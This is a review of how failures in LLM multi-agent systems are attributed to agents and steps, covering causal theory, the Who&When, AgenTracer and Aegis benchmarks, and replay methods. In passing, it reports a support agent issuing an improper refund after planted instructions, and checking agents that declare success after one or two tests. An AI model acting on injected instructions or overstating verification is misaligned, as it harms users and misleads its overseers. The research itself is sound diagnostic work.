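# The single-decisive-error assumption in automated failure attribution for multi-agent AI systems

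## Failure attribution and the kinds of cause it has to describe

In an LLM multi-agent system, several instances of a large language model (LLM) work together on one task. By the definition in Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, each instance has its own conversation context, and code coordinates the instances. Each instance, or agent, has a role, such as planning, programming or testing. In many designs, one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task and assigns the parts. Agents send each other instructions and results in messages. In the widely used turn-based design, exactly one agent acts at a time. One agent's turn is a step, and the recorded sequence of messages and actions in one run is its trace.

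Failure attribution is the task of identifying which parts of a failed run are responsible for the failure, which developers have to do before they can fix anything. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle, in which developers test the system, work out by hand which component failed, change it, and test again. Attribution gets harder as traces grow, because an error in an early message can pass through several agents before anything looks wrong. The paper proposes automating the work, and its Who&When benchmark requires a label of exactly one agent and one step. The label is meant to mark the decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success.

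*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, observes that most attribution methods still assume one cause with one effect. Philosophers and lawyers have long known of cases where that assumption fails, and a very small team of agents can reproduce them.

### Causes in a three-agent run

Suppose, for example, that a user asks a team made up of a planner, a solver and a checker for the total price of 12 train tickets. Each ticket costs 40 euros this year, up from 35 last year, and groups of ten or more get 10 per cent off, so the right answer is 432 euros. The planner reads the request and writes an instruction. The solver sees only that instruction and does the calculation. The checker repeats the solver's arithmetic before the team returns the answer.

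In the simplest failure, the planner misreads the rule as starting the discount at twenty tickets and instructs the solver to charge full fare. The solver multiplies 12 by 40, the checker gets the same product, and the user receives 480. Under the but-for test used in law, an act is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The solver would have returned 432 if the planner had read the rule correctly, so the misreading passes the test, and a single label naming the planner at step 1 describes this run well.

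Suppose instead that the planner reads the discount rule correctly but attaches the fare lists for both years without marking the current one. The solver uses the first list without checking its date and returns 378. The failure would have been avoided if the solver had checked the date or the planner had attached only the current list. This is joint causation, in which two errors together produce a failure that neither would have produced alone. Both errors pass the but-for test, so the run contains two decisive errors, but a label that allows only one has to omit the other.

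In overdetermination, the reverse case, each of two errors is enough on its own to make the answer wrong. Suppose the planner misreads the discount rule, as in the first run, and the solver separately looks up last year's fare, so the user gets 420. Correcting only the planner's error changes the total to 378, and correcting only the solver's changes it to 480. Both totals are still wrong, so neither error passes the but-for test and the run has no decisive error.

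Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, expresses the contrast in two equations. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not, and let M be 1 if an arsonist drops a match and 0 if not. In a wet forest that needs both to burn, fire = min(L, M). In a dry forest where either is enough, fire = max(L, M). With L = M = 1, there is a fire in both forests. Setting L to 0 prevents the fire in the wet forest but not in the dry one.

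Which equation applies can depend on how someone describes the failure. The two errors in the ticket run overdetermine the failure if it is described as "a wrong total", because either error alone would have made the total wrong. If the failure is "the total 420", both errors were necessary, so the run is a case of joint causation. Halpern accepts this dependence. He holds that a causal claim is relative to a model, and that people who disagree about the cause are often disagreeing about the model.

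Preemption is harder to spot. The planner again misreads the discount rule, but the solver finds a saved total from last year's booking, 378 euros, and returns that without ever opening the instruction. The planner's error could have made the answer wrong, but the solver's shortcut did so first. Halpern illustrates preemption with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Suzy's throw is plainly the cause, yet it fails the but-for test, because Billy's throw was accurate and would have shattered the bottle without hers.

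| Kind of cause | Total in the run | Planner corrected | Solver corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint causation | 378 | 432 | 432 | 432 |
| Overdetermination | 420 | 378 | 480 | 432 |
| Preemption | 378 | 378 | 480 | 432 |

The last two rows are identical if only right or wrong is recorded. They differ in whether the solver used the planner's instruction in the middle of the run. Halpern makes the same point about the bottle example, where the two throwers can be distinguished only if the model includes a variable for whether Billy's rock hit.

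The definition he reviews, which he developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, repairs the but-for test by requiring only that the outcome depend on the cause under some contingency. In the overdetermined run, if the solver's fare is corrected, whether the total is right depends on what the planner wrote, so the planner's error counts as a cause. The definition also restricts which contingencies are allowed. In the preempted run, the instruction's contents cannot affect the outcome as long as the solver leaves it unopened, so the planner's error does not count. Theorists still dispute the details. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) objects to where the Halpern–Pearl definition draws the line between the two cases, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several later revisions, including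 one by Halpern.

A cause can be an omission, meaning a required action that an agent did not take. Suppose the checker's role also requires it to compare the answer with the user's request, and it skips the comparison, so the planner's misreading goes uncaught. The omission and the planner's error both pass the but-for test. Anthropic reports a common version of this omission, in which a checking agent runs one or two tests, sees them pass and declares success.

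Omissions are hard to attribute to a single step. If the orchestrating code never called the checker, the trace has no checker step to label. It is also unclear whose inaction counts as the cause. In Halpern's example, a doctor forgets to treat a patient, and 99 other doctors do not treat him either. Halpern blames only the assigned doctor by adding an ordering of normality to the model, in which it is normal for assigned doctors to treat their patients and for other doctors not to. In a team of agents, that ordering has to come from the agents' written roles, and if those are vague, it is unclear which agent is responsible for the omission.

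Finally, small errors can add up to a failure even when none is large enough to notice. Suppose the user accepts any total within 5 euros of the correct 432, and the three agents restate the total to each other eight times, losing 2 euros each time. The final answer is 416. Correcting any one restatement gives 418, which is still wrong, and six must be corrected before the answer is acceptable. Each restatement would be harmless on its own. Any three are enough to cause the failure, but no particular three are necessary.

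Real agents do drift. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between agents and found that some abandoned their assigned roles to mirror their partners. This behaviour began as conversations passed about seven turns, and tests of single agents could not predict it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which sorts 3,211 failed runs by type of failure, concludes that isolated first mistakes mattered less than failures to repair, verify and agree. Because its counts show only which failures occur together, they do not establish which of them caused the bad outcome.

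### Testing a cause by running it again

All the corrected totals above come from arithmetic, but with real agents somebody has to find out what would have happened. An intervention sets one thing to a chosen value from outside and lets everything that depends on it respond as usual. In Halpern's equations, preventing the arsonist's act means replacing the equation for M with M = 0 and leaving the other equations alone. Counterfactual replay intervenes on a recorded run by changing one part, running the rest again, and checking whether the outcome changes. *CausalFlow* (2026), a typical example, keeps the steps before the suspect one, replaces that step, reruns all later steps, and attributes the failure to the original step if the run now succeeds.

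Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a reader of a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. In the preempted run, for example, the planner's misreading is visible in the transcript and is the sort of error that ruins answers, but it did not cause the failure.

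One difficulty with replay is choosing what to put in place of the suspect step. *CausalFlow* gives a language model feedback about the failure, asks it for several corrected versions of the step, and counts the step as responsible if any version rescues the run. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, mostly resamples the step from the same agent in the same situation. The two methods can give different results for the solver in the first ticket run. A model told that 480 was wrong might well write 432, which would make the solver responsible. But the solver, given only the planner's instruction, would answer 480 every time, so resampling its step would not rescue the run.

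Language models' outputs also vary from run to run, so a single replay is weak evidence. Shah repeats each replay many times and compares how often the outcome is bad. But resampling an early, irrelevant step also resamples everything after it, including the step that mattered, so the irrelevant step seems to have an effect. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose resampling still makes a measurable difference. No such rule is enough for joint causation. Suppose a failure needs two bad steps. If the experimenter holds one bad while testing the other, each looks fully responsible, and the two effects add up to about twice the total. Each looks almost irrelevant if the experimenter lets the other step vary.

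The restored run must also match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 mid-run states in an environment whose tools fail at random, and restored each one five times. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the random-number sequence, and restoring that position removed every difference. The experiment used a fixed script in place of a language model, and the final score never changed, so it is still unclear how much such mismatches distort attributions for real agents.

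### Cause, fault and repair point

An agent can cause a failure without being at fault for it. In the first ticket run, changing the solver's 480 to 432 would have corrected the answer, so the solver's step passes the but-for test, as the planner's does. But the solver did what its instruction required, and it never saw the user's request. *BLADE* (2026) notes more generally that a wrong decision may faithfully copy an earlier mistake. Halpern gives a parallel example of a doctor whose drug kills a patient. The treatment caused the death, but the doctor may not be to blame if nobody could have expected him to know about the side effect.

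An agent can also be at fault without causing the failure. Suppose the checker in that run approved 480 without redoing the multiplication. It neglected its job, but 12 times 40 is 480, so checking would have changed nothing. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system that also assigns formal degrees of responsibility, separates fault from causation using four headings from negligence law: duty (what the agent had to do), breach (whether it failed to do it), causation (whether the breach made a difference) and harm (what damage resulted).

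The best place to repair the system may be somewhere else. A developer could reword the prompt so that the planner reads discount rules more carefully. Or the developer could send the user's original request to the checker and require a comparison, which would catch this misreading and many others. Knowing which agent was at fault doesn't determine which change to make, because that depends on cost and on what is likely to go wrong in future runs.

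Work on attribution often conflates these questions. *DCFA* (2026) defends the search for the decisive error by arguing that this error is the most actionable point for repair. That may often be true, but it is a claim about what developers can usefully change, and a replay that rescues one run cannot establish it. Qi and colleagues also warn against confusing the point where a failure appears, the factor that triggered it and the party that should be held responsible. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent grants an improper refund because a message contained planted instructions. The step that issues the refund only carries out a decision made one step earlier. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a separate term, "final failure symptom", for the step where the bad outcome becomes visible.

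### Edges, pairs and motifs

Several alternatives to the single label attribute failure to something other than a step. One is the interaction edge, a directed link from a message's sender to the agent that receives and uses the message. The first ticket run has an edge from planner to solver because the solver used the planner's message, which contained the misreading. In the preempted run, the planner sent the same message, but the solver never used it, so there is no edge.

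It is difficult to observe whether a decision used its source, and methods often infer it. *CoLFA* (2026) links an agent's step to the most recent earlier step in which another agent assigned it work. That rule would also link the planner and solver in the preempted run. *BLADE* judges how the receiving decision used its source, which is closer to what the definition requires.

An agent pair is two agents jointly credited with an effect that neither has alone, such as the planner that misread the rule and the checker that skipped the comparison. Two agents can form a pair without exchanging any messages, and so without an edge between them. There can also be an edge but no pair, as in the first ticket run, where the whole failure passed along the edge but came from the planner alone.

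A message motif is a small pattern of exchanges that recurs across runs. Suppose the solver writes that 480 is right because the checker has confirmed it, and the checker approves 480 because the solver has verified it, though neither has checked anything. If this mutual confirmation recurs across runs, it is a motif, and a developer might try to prevent it without deciding which agent started it. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) counts comparable shapes, such as loops, two-way links and triangles, in state diagrams built from traces. Loops were more common in the failed runs of coding agents, but on some web tasks they were more common in successful runs, so finding a motif in a failed run is weak evidence that it caused the failure.

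## Who&When: one agent and one step for each failed run

Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error formally, and most later work on failure attribution reuses their definition. In their notation, agent i acts at step t, and τ is the full sequence of states and actions in a run. The outcome function Z(τ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds.

To test a mistake that agent i made at step t, replace its action with a correct one, leave the earlier steps as they were, and continue from there. Call the corrected run τ(i,t). The decisive-error indicator is then

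Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0, and 0 otherwise.

This is the but-for test applied to a particular agent and step. Several mistakes in one run can have an indicator of 1, so Zhang and colleagues collect their agent-step pairs in a set, C(τ), and pick the pair with the smallest t. In the ticket run with joint causation, C(τ) contains both the planner's unmarked fare list at step 1 and the solver's unchecked date at step 2, but the label includes only the planner's error. Picking the earliest error is a convention, because both have the same indicator value and nothing else in the definition ranks them.

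The corrected run is less clearly defined. Zhang and colleagues write that after the correction, the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". This could mean that the later agents respond to the corrected action as they normally would, or that someone corrects their actions too. The two readings give different results for the overdetermined ticket run. If the solver behaves as before, correcting the planner gives a total of 378, which is still wrong, so C(τ) is empty and the run has no label. If the solver's fare is also corrected, the total is 432 and the planner's misreading becomes decisive. Under the second reading, the first mistake in a failed run will nearly always be decisive, because all later mistakes are corrected too.

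### How three experts labelled 184 failures

The Who&When dataset has 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single query, and each contributed one run. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents with specialities such as browsing the web and reading local files. The queries come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of realistic questions for AI assistants. Runs from the CaptainAgent systems have 5 to 10 steps, and those from Magentic-One have 5 to 130.

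Three experts on AI agents divided the runs equally. For each run, they recorded one responsible agent, one step and a reason, and marked every label they were unsure of. They then discussed the uncertain labels until all three agreed, instead of taking a majority vote. Finally, each expert checked another's labels, and they discussed and relabelled any run where they found a problem. The work took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run, and each expert was uncertain about 15 to 30 per cent of the labels.

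Zhang and colleagues attribute some of this uncertainty to the runs themselves, many of which contain mistakes by several agents. The annotator has to choose the most serious mistake, and Zhang and colleagues concede that this choice can be subjective. A later study, DoVer, re-examined 29 of the cases, considering repairs in more than one place. In some Who&When traces, a verifier also did not flag an error, and a label that names the original error leaves out the verifier.

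The experts' written guideline doesn't quite match the formula. The formula selects the earliest decisive error, whichever agent made it. Under the guideline, the annotator first chooses an agent, taking the one with the most serious mistake if several erred, and then chooses one of that agent's steps. In the joint-causation ticket run, an expert who thinks using an unchecked fare is worse than attaching an unmarked list would name the solver at step 2, but the formula gives the planner at step 1. The guideline also requires the annotator to name one agent even when none made an obvious mistake, whereas the formula gives no label if C(τ) is empty.

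The labels also rest on expert judgement, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* points out. The experts read the logs and visited the websites that the agents had used, but they did not replay the runs. A Who&When label is therefore an expert's estimate of Δ, and accuracy on the benchmark measures agreement with that estimate.

### Accuracy in 2025 and in late 2026

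Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model in place of the experts. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers mistaken. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step is left.

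In the summary by Zhang and colleagues, all-at-once had the highest agent accuracy, 53.5 per cent, but its step accuracy was only 8.7 per cent. Step-by-step had the highest step accuracy, 14.2 per cent, with an agent accuracy of 32.1 per cent. Picking steps at random would have given a step accuracy of 11.6 per cent. These figures are averages over the two parts of the dataset, both with and without giving the judge the correct answer to the query. On the longest hand-crafted logs, all three methods scored close to zero.

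Those results were obtained with GPT-4o in early 2025. In the comparisons published by late 2026, the highest step accuracies on the full dataset were about 55 per cent for the algorithm-generated runs and 36 per cent for the hand-crafted ones. Both figures come from *CoLFA*, which reran ten earlier methods on all 184 traces with the correct answer supplied. The CoLFA method mainly shows the judge the steps connected to the final result by hand-offs or shared content. RAFFLES, an older method that examines a trace over several rounds, did best on the hand-crafted runs.

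*Error-Propagation Modeling* reports the best result on the full dataset among methods that aren't given the task's correct answer. Its method, EMFA, asks a model to trace backwards from the visible failure, list up to four candidate errors, and judge which one, if fixed, would have made the run succeed. EMFA used GPT-4o, the same model as the original experiments, so the improvement over the 2025 results came mostly from the procedure.

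| Method | Judge model | Correct answer supplied | Algorithm-generated, step accuracy (%) | Hand-crafted, step accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step (2025) | GPT-4o | no | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Step-by-step (2025) | GPT-4o | yes | 25.5 | 7.0 |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | no | 50.0 | 32.8 |
| *CoLFA* | GLM-5.3-Flash | yes | 54.8 | 29.3 |
| *CoLFA* | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | yes | 52.4 | 32.8 |
| RAFFLES | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | yes | 47.6 | 36.2 |

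Naming the agent is still easier than naming the step. In the same two studies, the best agent accuracy was 71.4 per cent on the algorithm-generated runs (CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and 74.1 per cent on the hand-crafted runs (EMFA).

Newer models also do far better when prompted directly, with no special procedure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several models this way. GPT-5.6 Terra found the labelled step in 52.4 per cent of algorithm-generated runs and 35.7 per cent of hand-crafted ones, and Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3 per cent of the hand-crafted runs. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 63 algorithm-generated and 28 hand-crafted runs, about half the benchmark, so 39.3 per cent would be 11 runs. The scores can't be ranked against those in the table.

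Rankings on Who&When are unreliable. CHIEF, a method that builds a causal graph of the run, has a step accuracy of 29.3 per cent on the hand-crafted runs in *Error-Propagation Modeling*. It scores about 24 per cent in *ReCast* (2026), whose own method trains a representation of each step and scores 45.4 and 33.3 per cent on the two parts. In the reruns for CoLFA, CHIEF scores 10 to 14 per cent. The models and protocols differ, and apparently that is enough to cut a method's score by more than half. The hand-crafted part is also so small that two runs change a score by 3.4 points, which is EMFA's whole lead over CHIEF.

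### The case for a single label

A single label gives a developer with a 130-step log a place to start reading. Qi and colleagues say that attribution in general narrows the search for what to improve. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a team of agents had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula and answered "North". A small model attributed the failure to a code error at step 6. The failure actually began at step 2, when the web-browsing agent fetched a file with the wrong date, but this became apparent only from evidence at step 11. A label pointing to step 2 would let a developer skip most of the log.

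Choosing the earliest error also makes sense because later mistakes are often copies of it, like the solver's 480 in the first ticket run. Fixing the original fixes the copies, so a list of every wrong step would give the developer more to read without identifying anything else to fix.

Even an inexact label can help. On the hand-crafted runs, GPT-4o with the all-at-once method almost never named the exact step, but 43 per cent of its answers fell within five steps of it. (In a short log, of course, an eleven-step window covers most of the run.)

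A single label also makes scoring simple. Each prediction either matches the label or doesn't, and the accuracy of random guessing is easy to calculate. If the answer can include several errors, researchers have to decide how much credit to give for finding one of two errors and how much to deduct for naming a harmless third step. Researchers could compare dozens of methods on Who&When within eighteen months partly because they never had to settle those questions.

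An exact score can still measure the wrong thing. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. It defines the decisive step as the earliest action after which the customer's goal is out of reach, and replay confirmed such a step in only 66 of 596 failures. In the rest, the agent gave up while the goal was still reachable, and by convention the label goes to the point where it gave up, near the end of the run. On such data, a rule that always names the last step, without reading any of the run, is right 67 to 96 per cent of the time.

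That finding shouldn't be applied directly to Who&When. Its figure of 66 depends on a narrower definition than Zhang and colleagues' formula, under which an agent's decision to give up could be a decisive error if carrying on would have led to success. Naagarajan and Streif also found that several published systems still clearly beat the best position-only rule on other data. Their remedy is still easy to apply. It subtracts the accuracy of the best rule that ignores the text, such as "always the first step" or "always the last", from a system's accuracy and reports the difference.

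Training is perhaps where the format has been most useful. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a small model, AgenTracer-8B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and receives a numerical reward for each. With t* for the labelled step and t for the predicted one, the reward for an answer in the right format is

R = 0.5 × exp(−(t − t*)² / 2) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent is right, otherwise 0).

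An exact answer scores 1, and naming the right agent but missing the step by one scores about 0.80. The model can learn from this partial credit, but the scoring needs a single target from which to measure distance. With the correct answer supplied, training raised step accuracy from 4.0 to 42.9 per cent on the algorithm-generated part of Who&When, and from 1.7 to 20.7 per cent on the hand-crafted part.

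The same reward penalises a model for finding the other error in a joint cause. In the joint-causation ticket run, the target is the planner at step 1. A model that names the solver at step 2 has found an error whose correction would also have saved the run, but it receives only 0.30. If the two errors were ten steps apart, it would receive almost nothing. Zheng and colleagues make the same assumption when they train a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations. They use the labelled step as the one positive example in each run and every other step as a negative. The classifier finds the labelled step much more often than the model's own answers do (47.6 per cent against 12.7 for one 7-billion-parameter model on the algorithm-generated runs). But the training treats any second decisive error in a run as a harmless step.

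Zhang, Wang and colleagues also gave AgenTracer-8B's diagnoses of failed runs to three multi-agent systems over three rounds of attempts, and the systems' performance rose by 4.8 to 14.2 per cent. Two standard methods of self-criticism did worse, and one of them often made the systems less accurate. These results are evidence that a tracer trained on single labels is useful. They are weaker evidence for the single label itself, because the systems received the tracer's full written reasoning, which can mention more than one error. The researchers also didn't train a tracer on sets of errors for comparison.

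Single labels can also be counted across runs. Zhang and colleagues found that the three judging methods are more reliable over many runs than on any single run (Finding 6 of the Who&When paper). They counted how often each Magentic-One agent was blamed in the hand-crafted runs. The web-browsing agent came first in the experts' labels and in the results of all three methods, and two of the methods also matched the experts' top two. So a developer could have used these methods to decide which agent to concentrate on, even though they were usually wrong about the individual step.

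Totals of this kind average out random mistakes but not the effects of the earliest-error rule. Suppose the planner misreads the discount in ten ticket runs, and each time the checker skips the comparison that would have caught the error. The totals are ten for the planner and none for the checker, although a working check would have prevented all ten failures. A developer who goes by the totals will rewrite the planner's prompt. That may be reasonable, but the developer won't learn that the checker is skipping the comparison. The test in Finding 6 can't detect this problem because it compares predicted single labels with the experts' single labels.

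### The same label in newer benchmarks

Later benchmarks are larger, but most still require a method to name one agent and one step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tests its method on Who&When and two newer collections, CORRECT-Error with 2,226 runs and TraceElephant with 176. Every run in all three has one decisive step and one responsible agent. LongRCA, which *CoLFA* also uses, has 1,140 runs with an average of 156 steps. The best method on LongRCA found the exact step 23.6 per cent of the time.

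Some researchers who use the format acknowledge that it leaves causes out. *Error-Propagation Modeling* notes in its problem statement that several agent–step pairs in one run may satisfy the counterfactual criterion, but it selects the earliest to match the benchmark. EMFA has up to four candidates when it makes its final choice. If a model judges that two of the repairs would each have worked, EMFA breaks the tie using written principles, such as preferring the step that introduced an error over steps that passed it on. The final output does not record that two repairs might have worked.

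Who&When Pro, a follow-up to the original benchmark, loosens the rule slightly. Some of its runs have more than one acceptable answer, according to *DeFA* (2026), which evaluates its own method on 300 of them. A judge therefore doesn't lose marks for naming an equally good step, but the answers don't show whether a run contains two necessary errors or one error whose location is disputed.

### AgenTracer: labels from replay and from injected faults

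Expert labelling takes 27 minutes a run, which is too slow for large datasets, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues produced labels automatically. They collected 4,655 runs from six multi-agent systems and used two methods to produce 2,476 labelled failures.

Counterfactual replay was used to label runs that had already failed. An analyser model, DeepSeek-R1, receives the whole run, any error messages and the correct solution. It proposes a small correction to the first step that shouldn't reveal the answer, and the system reruns everything after that step. If the run still fails, the analyser moves on to the next step. The search stops when a corrected run succeeds, and the corrected step and its agent become the label.

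This replaces an expert's estimate with an actual rerun, which is a clear improvement over Who&When. But testing stops once one repair works, so the dataset can't show how many of its failures had a second decisive error. A run that no single correction fixes also never gets a label. The overdetermined ticket run is one example if the analyser corrects only the local mistake, since the total is still wrong after either repair. Leaving out these runs makes the dataset seem to support the single-cause assumption, which they contradict.

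The labelling may not have followed this procedure closely. The published algorithm tries every step in order, but under the prompt in the paper's appendix, the analyser itself picks the mistaken step and suggests a fix. If the system reran only the steps the analyser picked, a successful replay would show that a step was decisive but not that it was the earliest decisive step.

The other route starts from a run that succeeded. The researchers pick a step at random, have a model corrupt the action there, and rerun the steps after it. If the run now fails, the corrupted step is the decisive error "by definition", in the paper's words.

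That is right in one sense. The original action led to success and the corrupted one to failure, so the corrupted step passes the but-for test unless random variation in the rerun caused the failure. But the experimenters control only how many faults they add, not how many decisive errors the failed run ends up with.

Suppose the experimenter takes a successful ticket run and corrupts the planner's instruction so that it misstates the discount rule. The checker then skips its comparison with the user's request, as it may also have done in the successful run, where the omission did no harm. The omission is now decisive too, so the run has two decisive errors although the experimenter injected only one fault.

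An injected label can contradict the earliest-error rule. Suppose that in a successful run the planner attaches both years' fare lists without marking the current one, and the solver checks the date and gets the right total, 432. The experimenter then corrupts the solver's step so that it skips the check, and the user receives 378. The injected label is the solver at step 2. But even if the solver still skipped the check, the total would have been 432 had the planner attached only the current list. The planner's step is therefore also decisive, and the formula selects the planner because its step comes first.

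Fault injection gives each failed run a single label, but it doesn't ensure that the run has only one decisive error, and it gives no reason to look for a second. An experimenter could measure how often a second one occurs by testing repairs at the other steps while keeping the injected fault in place. AgenTracer-8B's improvement on Who&When shows that training on the automatic labels also helps with natural failures. It doesn't show that those failures had one cause each, because the Who&When labels also name only one agent and one step per run.

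### Aegis: several faulty agents, but no steps

*Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also injects faults into successful runs, but allows more than one per run. Each label is a set of pairs, and each pair gives an agent and the types of error it committed. There are 14 types, including withholding information from other agents and skipping a verification. A run can therefore have several faulty agents, and this happens regularly in the dataset, which contains 24,843 injected errors in 9,533 failed runs, or about 2.6 per run. The labels don't include steps, so a developer learns which agents went wrong and how, but not when.

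To build the dataset, Kong and colleagues collect successful runs with the agents' randomness turned down as far as possible. A second model then follows a plan that lists which agents to corrupt and how, either altering what an agent reads before acting or replacing what the agent says. If the run fails, it enters the dataset with the plan as its label.

A plan lists what the experimenters did, and some items on it may have had nothing to do with the failure. In MacNet, one of the six systems, they corrupted an average of 3.6 agents out of 4, so a label there shows little more than that nearly every agent was faulty. The label would be the same whether all the faults were needed, any one of them would have been enough, or one caused the failure and the others were harmless. In Magentic-One, the average was 1.0 agents out of 5, which is effectively the single-agent label again.

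Kong and colleagues checked the injected labels by having three experts classify the root-cause error in 100 runs without seeing those labels. On the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement was 0.85 with one another and 0.81 with the injected labels. This is good evidence that people can recognise the injected errors, but it doesn't establish that each error helped to cause the failure.

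The larger labels also make scoring more complicated. Kong and colleagues use F1, which combines the share of true items a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct, and calculate it separately for agents, error types and pairs of the two. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on Aegis examples raised its agent score on the Aegis test set from 35.8 to 76.5. On Who&When, the same training raised it only from 49.9 to 51.1, and a version trained by reinforcement learning reached 54.4. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap, since performance on Who&When began to fall after two passes through the training data. Who&When also accepts only one agent per run, so a model that has learned to name two loses marks for the second even if that agent contributed to the failure.

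Determining what the faults injected by Aegis did would take only a few more runs. With two injected faults, the experimenter already has the run with neither and the run with both, and would only need to run each fault alone. If both of those runs succeed, the failure required the two faults together, and if both fail, either fault alone was enough to cause it.

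## A run with two errors: which step each definition selects

Consider a run with four steps. Agent A acts at step 1, agent C forwards A's work at step 2, agent B acts at step 3, and C returns the answer at step 4. A and B each make an error, and C makes none. Let a be 1 if step 1 is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for step 3. If the errors cause the failure jointly, so that both are needed, failure = min(a, b). If they overdetermine it, so that either is enough, failure = max(a, b). Suppose also that A and B err independently, each with probability q = 0.3, and that no later step undoes an error.

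Because both agents erred, the definitions in this section do not all select the same step. If only one agent had erred, every definition would select that agent's step.

### Who&When: what happens after the correction

In the joint run, correcting either error makes it succeed, whatever the later agents do. Both errors are therefore decisive, and the Who&When rule selects A because it is the earlier one.

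Which step counts as decisive in the overdetermined run, as in the overdetermined ticket run, depends on how one reads the correction Zhang and colleagues describe. If the later actions stay as they were, one error always remains and no step qualifies. If the later actions become correct too, A is the only decisive error, and the analysis leaves out B's error even though it would have made the run fail by itself.

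A third possibility is that the later agents run again after a correction. If A is corrected, B errs on the rerun with probability 0.3, so the run succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Correcting B never makes the run succeed. A single replay would therefore identify A's error as decisive in 70 per cent of attempts and find no decisive error in the rest.

Later papers mostly describe this third version. In AgenTracer's definition, Zhang, Wang and colleagues simulate all later steps again after a perfect correction. *Error-Propagation Modeling* lets the later execution "unfold accordingly", and *DeFA* has it continue from the corrected state. But the last two papers use a language model to judge what would happen, then score its answers against the Who&When labels. Experts assigned those labels without replaying any runs, so a method could follow its own definition correctly and still be marked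 wrong.

A definition that reruns the agents also needs a rule for turning a probability into a yes or no. *CausalFlow* counts a step as responsible if any of three replacements rescues the run. If all three replacements correct A's mistake, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3³, or 97 per cent. A rule that required all three to succeed would count A only 34 per cent of the time. (On three of its four benchmarks, CausalFlow has a model predict the outcome instead of rerunning the later steps.)

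The correction may not last, either. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied the written reasoning of single models and had to resample repeatedly, because a model may repeat a step after they remove it. If A acted again later in the run and made the same mistake, a replay could fail even though the error at step 1 mattered.

A rerun can also succeed by chance, which makes the correction look effective when it wasn't. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for this by using the agent's original action as a placebo. The benchmark restores a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, substitutes a new action and lets the agent continue five times. It then does the same with the original action. The score, called causal repair, is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the original one.

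Canale and Soulis experiment with single agents in a simulated back office, but their score can also be computed for the two-error run. In the joint version, correcting A always succeeds, but replaying A's original error also succeeds 70 per cent of the time, because B usually gets its step right on a second try. A's score is therefore 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Replaying B's error always fails, so B's score is 1. The best repair is at B, whereas Who&When selects A. In the overdetermined version, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0. Canale and Soulis accept this kind of divergence and state that an effective repair need not be at the earliest cause.

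The benchmark would probably leave out the joint run. It keeps a failure only if restarting at the first irreversible action, such as a refund, succeeds at most 20 per cent of the time. If the joint run's first irreversible action came before step 3, 70 per cent of restarts would succeed. This filter makes the scores more stable, but it removes failures that needed two unlucky errors in the same run.

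### TraceElephant: the step where failure becomes inevitable

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different definition for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They consider all feasible ways in which a run could continue after step t. The decisive step is the earliest t after which every continuation fails:

t* = min { t : all feasible continuations of steps 1 to t end in failure }.

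In the joint run, B could still act correctly after A's error, so failure becomes inevitable only at step 3 and the label is B. In the overdetermined run, A's error makes failure inevitable at step 1, so the label is A even though B also errs later.

Taken literally, "all" is too strong for language models. Their outputs vary, and a later agent nearly always has some small chance of noticing and fixing a mistake, so failure would rarely be inevitable before the last few steps. Annotators therefore need some idea of which recoveries to expect. Chen and colleagues say in words, though not in the formula, that if a later verifier or orchestrator has the explicit job of catching an error, the decisive step is the one where it fails to do so.

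In the ticket run, the planner misreads the discount rule and the checker skips its comparison with the user's request. Who&When's earliest-error rule selects the planner. TraceElephant's rule selects the checker, because the run was recoverable until the checker skipped the comparison. This corrects the bias against omissions, but the label now leaves out the planner's misreading.

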